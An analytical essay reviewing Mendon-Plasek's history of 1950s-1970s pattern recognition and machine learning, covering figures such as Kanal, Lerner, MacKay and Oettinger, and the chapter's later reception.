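Laveen Kanal edited the proceedings of the first pattern recognition workshop held by the IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers. He wrote in 1968 that theory and practice had mostly developed separately. People who built machines asked why they needed theory if the machine worked, and theorists made things worse by presenting everything as theorems and proofs. Mendon-Plasek adds that the builders' indifference to theory was risky for their careers and for their sponsors, because without theory they could rarely tell how hard a new problem would be until they had spent years on it.

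Some people worked on both sides of the rift that Kanal described. Duda, Hart and Munson's 1967 report to the US Army, *Graphical-Data-Processing Research Study and Experimental Investigation*, covered preprocessing, classification and context analysis for hand-printed text. Six years later, Duda and Hart published one of the field's main theoretical textbooks.

The field also had low status, since many outsiders regarded it as applied engineering and a poor basis for a career. In his 1969 preface to a conference volume, Satosi Watanabe called pattern recognition one of the most ambitious scientific ventures of the century, but he also hoped to raise it above "a programming stunt". He thought researchers should find out where their methods would stop working.

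Louis Fein had already asked for something like this at the 1966 workshop, in a paper on "impotence principles" for machine intelligence. An impotence principle is a statement that something cannot be done. The second law of thermodynamics, for example, rules out an engine that runs in a cycle and converts all the heat it absorbs into work. Fein held that such limits are the most secure knowledge a science has, and complained that people who worked on computers had ignored them. Mendon-Plasek lists Fein's examples from physics and mathematics but gives none for machines. Pattern recognition did have some candidates. One modest example is Selfridge's remark that counting blobs could never separate a C from a U. Chow's minimum risk is more general, since no classifier that uses the same measurements, under the same noise and loss function, can do better on average.

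In 1971 the Russian scientist Alexander Lerner gave a paper, "A 'Crisis' in the Theory of Pattern Recognition", that asked what was supposed to be new about the theory. He argued that learning no longer seemed mysterious because it had become a matter of minimising a loss. This helped the mathematics but made it harder to argue for a separate discipline, since statisticians following Wald were already minimising losses.

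Lerner started from the fact that several rules can do equally well on the same examples. He said physicists face the same difficulty, because facts alone don't single out the true theory, and that they overcome it by intuition. His "computer intuition" was an order imposed on the possible rules in advance, which lets the machine choose among those with the lowest loss on the examples. This addresses the problem, but the examples can't supply the order, so it has to come from elsewhere.

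Duda and Hart's 1973 textbook, *Pattern Classification and Scene Analysis*, gave Bayesian decision theory, supervised learning and unsupervised learning a chapter each. In the preface, they admitted that the variety of disciplines involved made the subject hard to write about. They explained that classification theory provides formal procedures once somebody has turned the patterns into vectors, or lists of numbers. They added that attempts to find a general way of producing the vectors had not been very useful, and that each problem area had developed its own methods.

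### How much the new framework settled

By 1974 pattern recognition had many of the outward marks of a discipline. In a survey from that year, which opens Agrawala's collection, Kanal counted more than 500 journal articles since 1968 in the English-language engineering literature alone. Researchers had a journal called *Pattern Recognition*, and their first international joint conference had met in 1973. There were more than half a dozen textbooks on the statistical approach, whereas for years the nearest equivalent had been a single monograph from 1965. If the second crisis was about conferences, training and a recognised name, researchers had gone a long way towards solving it.

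Researchers had made less progress on comparing machines. Kanal wrote that many published comparisons of classifiers left him unsure how general or objective their conclusions were. Researchers still tested new algorithms on small sets of characters, in what he called "show and tell" experiments, and had only begun to share standard data. One study judged eight classification procedures by seven reasonable-sounding conditions, but the results showed little about which procedure was better.

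Theorists had produced some useful results, including rules of thumb for how many examples a designer needs per feature and better ways to estimate a classifier's error rate from limited data. They had also proved that a very simple method, giving each new item the label of the most similar labelled example, has at most twice the lowest possible error rate. But the proof assumes an unlimited supply of examples, and Kanal noted that behaviour on small samples was much less certain.

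Evidence in Mendon-Plasek's own chapter counts against his use of the word "resolution" in the abstract. He writes that many builders largely ignored the statistical framework until the early 1970s, and that the field still seemed a collection of diverse activities despite the two categories of learning. He quotes Kanal and B. Chandrasekaran, who judged in 1969 that decision theory had made a difference only where researchers added a good deal of "heuristic thinking". In his 1974 survey, Kanal described the builders' impatience with theory in almost the same words he had used in his 1968 preface. In 1977 Agrawala wrote that the right approach to a practical problem was still rarely clear, and that early work on OCR had relied on ad hoc techniques.

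The distinction between supervised and unsupervised learning was not yet the obvious way to organise the subject either. Kanal first separated statistical methods from linguistic ones, which describe a pattern by a grammar of its parts, such as the strokes in a letter. He then divided statistical classification by how much the designer knows about the probability distributions, and subdivided those categories by whether the examples have labels. Duda and Hart's chapter titles fit Mendon-Plasek's account much better, but their book was one of several textbooks.

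The evidence supports the narrower claim that by 1973 there was a standard way to set up a problem. Researchers could represent each item as a list of measurements, assign a loss to each mistake, and estimate the rest from examples with or without labels. Students could learn this from a textbook while researchers still disagreed about which machine was best and which features to use. That is enough for Mendon-Plasek's argument about problem-framing, which depends on researchers having shared habits but not on their having settled their disputes. The narrower claim also fits better with his later *Genealogies of Machine Learning, 1950-1995* (Mendon-Plasek, 2022), which describes the development of machine learning as "disordered" and dependent on separate communities, each with its own problems and techniques.

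## 2021 to 2026: the author's later work and the chapter's reception

Mendon-Plasek ends the chapter by criticizing existing histories of machine learning, which he thinks tend to treat neural networks, systems built from many simple connected units, as the whole subject. The usual landmarks include Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's mathematical model of nerve cells (1943), Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a machine that learned to sort patterns, and Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book on what perceptrons can't do. In these histories, little seems to happen after that until neural networks return in the 1980s. They explain the gaps by "AI winters", periods when funding and interest fell sharply.

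Mendon-Plasek thinks the years from the early 1950s to the mid-1970s were unusually productive because pattern recognition researchers were settling what a useful question looked like. He sorts their work into three groups, only one of which includes neural networks. Kanal counted 500-odd journal articles from 1968 to 1974, supposedly barren years, which gives Mendon-Plasek's view some support. But a field can publish a lot and still progress slowly, as Kanal's own complaints suggest. A list of landmarks can also mislead about influence. Some histories give a prominent place to Pandemonium, Selfridge's 1958 design for a system that learned the features of letters, but according to Mendon-Plasek few people imitated it.

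He also objects to the lessons of such stories. If researchers brought on the AI winters by promising too much, the lesson is that they should be more modest. He mentions another explanation, that the winters resulted from a shake-up at the US Department of Defense in which AI was an afterthought. If so, researchers had little control over their fate. He cites no source for this explanation, but his main argument doesn't depend on it.

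Dominique Cardon, Jean-Philippe Cointet and Antoine Mazières offer a rival history in *Neurons Spike Back* (2018). As Mendon-Plasek summarises it, they mapped which technical publications were cited together and found two camps, a connectionist one (neural networks and their relatives) and a symbolic one (programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules). Connectionist publications outnumbered symbolic ones from the 1940s to the mid-1960s. The three researchers describe the rest of the century as a contest between the camps, interrupted by AI winters (periods of reduced funding and interest).

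Their count agrees with Mendon-Plasek's argument in a 2016 essay that early machine learning produced more publications than early AI. The disagreement is over whether two camps are enough. Selfridge and Dinneen's mixture of programs and statistics doesn't fit easily into either, and Chow's decision rule doesn't need neurons. In *The Missing Interdiscipline*, a survey of writing on the history of machine learning, Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog add that histories built on counts, including this one, can reveal a trend but usually can't explain it.

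### Knuth's complaint

Mendon-Plasek connects the winter histories with the idea that history of science exists to help scientists do better science. He finds the same idea in Donald Knuth, author of *The Art of Computer Programming*, who complained in a 2014 lecture that historians were dumbing down the history of computer science. Knuth wanted histories that showed how discoveries and failures happen. For instance, he thought he could teach better if he understood why Leibniz "didn't get it".

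"Let Knuth have his technical histories", Mendon-Plasek replies. He says he does not want to criticise such uses of history, any more than he would tell people to read a poem only for particular results. But people write histories for different purposes, and his was to find out how learning machines came to seem a good way to make social decisions.

Knuth's and Mendon-Plasek's views are closer than this exchange suggests. According to Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog, Knuth accepted that social and political questions mattered but objected to historians dropping the technical ones. Mendon-Plasek gives a technical explanation for the spread of decision theory, which is that it works the same way whatever features an engineer picks. However, he uses almost no mathematics, and a computer scientist could not work out from the chapter when Chow's machine would reject a character.

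The historian Thomas Haigh gave Knuth a more practical answer in 2015, arguing that nobody would write the histories Knuth wanted unless computer scientists joined in and created the funding, posts, doctoral places and journals for them. Haigh also wrote about the AI winters in *Between the Booms*, a column in Communications of the ACM. According to its subtitle, AI "got more interesting" after people stopped caring, which makes the winter a matter of public attention, separate from the state of the research. The column opens with the science fiction writer Ted Chiang's suggestion that "applied statistics" would have been a better name than artificial intelligence. That name would suit Chow's work well, but not the work of the people Mendon-Plasek studied next.

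### Back to 1949

In May 2021, five months after the chapter came out, Mendon-Plasek gave a lecture, *How 1950s ideas about creativity in machine learning…* (Mendon-Plasek, 2021), drawing on thousands of technical articles and more than 12 archives. He kept the chapter's two crises, over comparing machines and defining the discipline, but focused on creativity, which the chapter touches on only in passing. He argued that creativity was what early researchers most wanted from a learning machine.

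His 2023 article traces this idea to before Selfridge. In *Histories of artificial intelligence*, Staley introduces the journal issue containing the article as a way to move beyond the usual origin stories, in which AI begins with Alan Turing in 1950 or at a Dartmouth College workshop in 1956. Mendon-Plasek offers three cases from the early 1950s.

The first is Donald MacKay, who later argued that a pattern is always a pattern for some agent. In a 1949 report he imagined an "autonomous artefact" that would gather information and contribute its own ideas to a conversation. The artefact would be predictable and unimaginative if it had too little random noise inside it, and would suffer something like hallucinations if it had too much. MacKay wanted just enough noise to produce ideas that the artefact could follow through logically.

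In 1951 MacKay asked how an artefact might recognise a triangle. It could compare each shape with a stored template, but it might then fail to recognise an unexpected triangle. MacKay preferred that it trace the outline, as a blindfolded person would with a finger. The artefact would recognise a triangle by the sequence of movements needed to trace it, and it could rearrange familiar movements into new sequences. Mendon-Plasek reads each new sequence as a hypothesis the artefact tries out. He infers that two artefacts given the same data could come to describe it differently, because each would build on its own history. MacKay expected an artefact capable of originality to have prejudices too.

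MacKay's artefact was a thought experiment. Anthony Oettinger, a new Harvard graduate spending a year at Cambridge, wrote two learning programs for EDSAC, one of the first general-purpose digital computers, and published them in 1952. The simpler one learned which shop stocked which item. The response-learning program had no set task. A person entered a number as a stimulus, and the program returned another number. The person then entered a third number to approve or disapprove, and repeated approval made the response habitual.

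Oettinger added random fluctuations, which sometimes triggered a different answer, and a gradual decay, which made the program forget. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a trainer wants the program to answer 7 whenever the stimulus is 3. The trainer disapproves of other answers until a fluctuation produces a 7, then approves every 7 that follows. To change the lesson, the trainer disapproves of the 7s and waits for another answer. The fluctuations cause mistakes, but they also make the program teachable, because without them it might never produce the new answer. In a letter, Oettinger called the final version of his paper "somewhat pessimistic" and said he had hoped for better results.

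The third case is a 1953 textbook by Andrew and Kathleen Booth, who built computers at Birkbeck College in London. Its last chapter discusses "machine learning", more than two years before the proposal for the Dartmouth workshop introduced the term "artificial intelligence". The Booths distinguished teaching a child a stated task from training a dog by reward and punishment without the dog ever knowing the goal. They thought the second method could train a program to print π, starting from random digits. They ranked intelligence by capacity for creative work, the rarest kind being the "production of completely new ideas not deducible from known data".

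Mendon-Plasek concludes that a distinct way of thinking about learning machines was already well established by then. His three cases are not very independent, though. Oettinger visited MacKay in February 1952 while he was revising his paper, and the Booths apparently took their examples from Oettinger without credit. These links are good evidence that the ideas passed from person to person, but weaker evidence that many people held them. Floyd Steele's use of "machine learning" in a separate conference paper in February 1953, which Mendon-Plasek cites, is a better sign that the ideas were widely held.

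The evidence linking the four researchers to later pattern recognition is also weak. All four soon moved on to other things, yet Mendon-Plasek writes that their conception of learning shaped what counted as a valuable problem in the field for three decades. He cites the 2020 chapter for this, but it begins with Selfridge in 1955 and doesn't trace a debt to Oettinger or the Booths. Selfridge could have seen MacKay's report, though Mendon-Plasek doesn't show that he read it. McCulloch circulated the report in the United States, and Selfridge had been the room-mate of McCulloch's collaborator Pitts.

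### How far the argument changed

Originality fits awkwardly with the chapter's account of how people came to trust machines, which was because the machines did one narrow job reliably. In a job such as reading postcodes, originality is unwanted. Mendon-Plasek had partly allowed for this by describing two registers in early pattern recognition, a pedestrian one concerned with reliability and a hubristic one that aimed to reproduce human perception. His later work is mostly about the hubristic register.

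Mendon-Plasek also came to describe ignorance-as-generality differently. In the lecture, he says that researchers themselves argued that doing without explicit definitions let their systems respond to more contexts. In the article, he is more careful, finding the idea implicit in the Booths' remark that a genius, told that the moon is made of green cheese, might consider the claim in detail and so stumble on a law of nature. Reading that remark as a defence of undefined categories takes a fair amount of interpretation.

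The article also claims that before the 1980s, pattern recognition researchers rarely, or only incidentally, justified learning programs by the percentage of labels they got right. This fits the early 1950s, when Oettinger compared his program's habits with conditioned reflexes and MacKay had no machine to score. It fits the 1960s less well, since Munson reported such a percentage and aimed for a higher one, despite his warnings about what it meant.

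The article does only slightly more than the chapter to connect reading letters with judging society. Mendon-Plasek says researchers hoped learning programs might encourage insight in political judgement as well as science, but his three cases deal with triangles, shops, the digits of π and laws of nature. The clearest political views in the article are those of Herbert Simon, who belonged to the AI side and thought organisations could make up for the limits of individual reason. Mendon-Plasek adds that some pattern recognition researchers hoped machine creativity would support a tolerant, plural society. For this he cites another historian's work on Cold War ideas of creativity, but he quotes no researcher who expressed the hope.

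His 2022 dissertation goes furthest beyond the chapter. ISERP lists the original project as covering 1948 to 2017, but the finished dissertation covers 1950 to 1995. In the chapter, he writes that the many meanings of "learning" had apparently narrowed to supervised and unsupervised by the late 1970s, and that AI adopted pattern recognition's methods soon afterwards. He describes machine learning in the dissertation as remaining disunited into the 1990s, with its methods entering AI under that name only in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

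The dissertation also describes pattern recognition researchers as nominalists, people who regarded categories as arbitrary but more or less useful. Mendon-Plasek notes that one of them proved that classification needs value judgments that logic and evidence can't supply. This is presumably Satosi Watanabe's "ugly duckling" theorem, which treats every possible grouping of a set of objects as a property that its members share. Two swans and a duckling can be grouped in eight ways, counting the empty grouping, and any two of the birds occur together in exactly two of them (the pair alone, and all three). For *n* objects, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² groupings. By this count the duckling resembles each swan as much as the swans resemble each other, unless somebody decides that some properties matter more than others. The theorem gives a mathematical reason for the engineering practice, reported in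 the chapter, of choosing features partly by taste.

Mendon-Plasek's most contentious claim is that AI researchers adopted machine learning because they had come to value induction, or reasoning from examples, and large mixed data sets as ways to understand and affect the world, not because machine learning performed better. This is more believable than it may sound, because researchers had trouble comparing machines, and a field without common tests has no neutral way to judge which methods perform better. But when a sponsor makes everyone take the same test, a better score can persuade people who don't share the values behind the test. Choosing the test also depends on values, so the two explanations could both be true of the same episode. The best evidence for his explanation would be AI researchers who adopted learning methods before those methods did well on shared tests.

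He is now extending the chapter's history in a first book, which his Purdue University profile describes as a "revisionist history of machine learning" from the Second World War to the present. The profile gives no title, publisher or date. The book would have to cover the decades after 1995, when most of the systems that worry him appeared. He was also a panelist at a congressional briefing in Washington that the American Historical Association organised and C-SPAN2 broadcast on 16 May 2026. According to Purdue University's *Congressional Briefing on the History of AI, Privacy and Security* (2026), the panel challenged simplified accounts of AI's development and stressed the variety of research communities and the role of national security. It also discussed how political decisions to limit privacy oversight and commercialise the internet had produced the data that machine learning now uses.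 The challenge to simplified accounts is close to the chapter's theme, though the university doesn't say which panelist raised it.

### Who has used the chapter

No sustained published critique of the chapter seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Mendon-Plasek himself has used it most directly. In the 2023 article, he cites it for Selfridge's hope that machines would act in ways nobody had programmed, for the related hope that they would suggest new hypotheses, and for the claim about three decades of influence.

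Humanities scholars have cited the collection as a whole. In *Critical AI*, Raley and Rhee (2023) introduce a journal issue on humanities research about AI and take the collection's title and contents as evidence that AI and machine learning have different associations and even different scholarly communities. They put history first among five kinds of work they want to see, and a chapter on 1960s pattern recognition is work of that kind. But citing the collection doesn't mean they accept Mendon-Plasek's account of those years.

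Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog are machine learning practitioners, one at a company in Warsaw and the other at Radboud University in the Netherlands. Their survey, finished no earlier than March 2025, covers more than 40 works. They quote Mendon-Plasek's description, in a 2016 essay, of the history of machine learning as "virtually nonexistent", and say that this is no longer true, though people in the field still neglect that history. They also discuss his argument in the essay that historians preoccupied with AI had overlooked the making of large labelled data sets, which carry human biases into the systems trained on them. They don't list the 2020 chapter, although it appears to meet their criteria, which suggests that it was not widely known among practitioners.

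They report that social and political histories often fail to attract practitioners, partly because practitioners feel they can't apply them directly in daily technical work. They still think these histories can help people reason about what machine learning does to society. The chapter partly answers the complaint, since an engineer could use Munson's warning about how the stages of a system depend on one another, or MacKay's insistence on specifying who a recogniser is for. But the engineer would have to extract these points from an argument about something else.

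Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog touch on a larger disagreement when they remark in passing that practitioners use history to decide what belongs to their field, and in this way keep machine learning closely tied to AI and more loosely to pattern recognition. If Mendon-Plasek is right about where machine learning got its way of posing problems, practitioners are wrong to tie it more closely to AI than to pattern recognition.
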